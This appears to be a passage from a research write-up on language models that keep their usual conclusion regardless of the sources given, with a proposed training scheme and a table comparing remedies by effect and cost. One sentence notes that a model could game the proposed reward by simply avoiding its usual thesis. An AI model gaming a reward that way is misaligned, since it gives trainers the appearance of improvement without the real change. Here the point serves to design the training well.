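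A model could learn to copy every figure correctly and still reach its usual conclusion. Training against framework lock would therefore need pairs of packets that support different theses, with a reward for changing the conclusion when the packet changes. Some packets should also support the model's usual thesis, because otherwise the model could earn the reward just by avoiding that thesis. Gains on ordinary tests would not show whether the training had worked, since distillation made one small model more accurate on scientific papers but less responsive to researchers' edits to those papers.

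### The remedies compared

The table lists the quantity that each remedy mainly changes. Except for the exhibits, the figures come from short answers, creative writing or tasks with checkable results, so finding out whether a remedy works on essays still requires a source swap with and without it.

| Remedy | Quantity changed | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of answers, with or without probabilities | Run-to-run variation | With probabilities, 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity in poems, stories and jokes; a plain list often does as well | Some loss of quality, mostly in smaller models |
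| Random choice among listed options | Run-to-run variation | 7.1 times the diversity on open-ended requests | Several calls per answer, and the choice ignores the sources |
| Ban on default choices | Run-to-run variation | Three favourite titles fell from 66% to 10% in a self-published experiment | New favourites appear, and a ban may exclude the best-supported thesis |
| Criticise, delete and start again | Run-to-run variation | The same titles fell from 66% to 6% | About 50% more time, and a new favourite |
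| Context-aware decoding | Source sensitivity | 7.8 points better on passages that contradict the model | 2.1 points worse on ordinary passages, 18% more tokens, and access to logits |
| Accept-or-Repair | Source sensitivity | 12.5 points better on contradicting passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones | 71% more tokens, access to logits, and a check that suits short answers |
| Separate run for each source | Source sensitivity, if the final step follows the evidence | Up to 15.8 points better on questions with misinformation | One or more calls per document |
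| Training for variety | Run-to-run variation | More varied attempts in mathematics and programming | New training, and a risk of rewarding unsupported theses |
| Training for fidelity | Source sensitivity | Better faithfulness, with generation 2.48 times as fast | Preference data and training |
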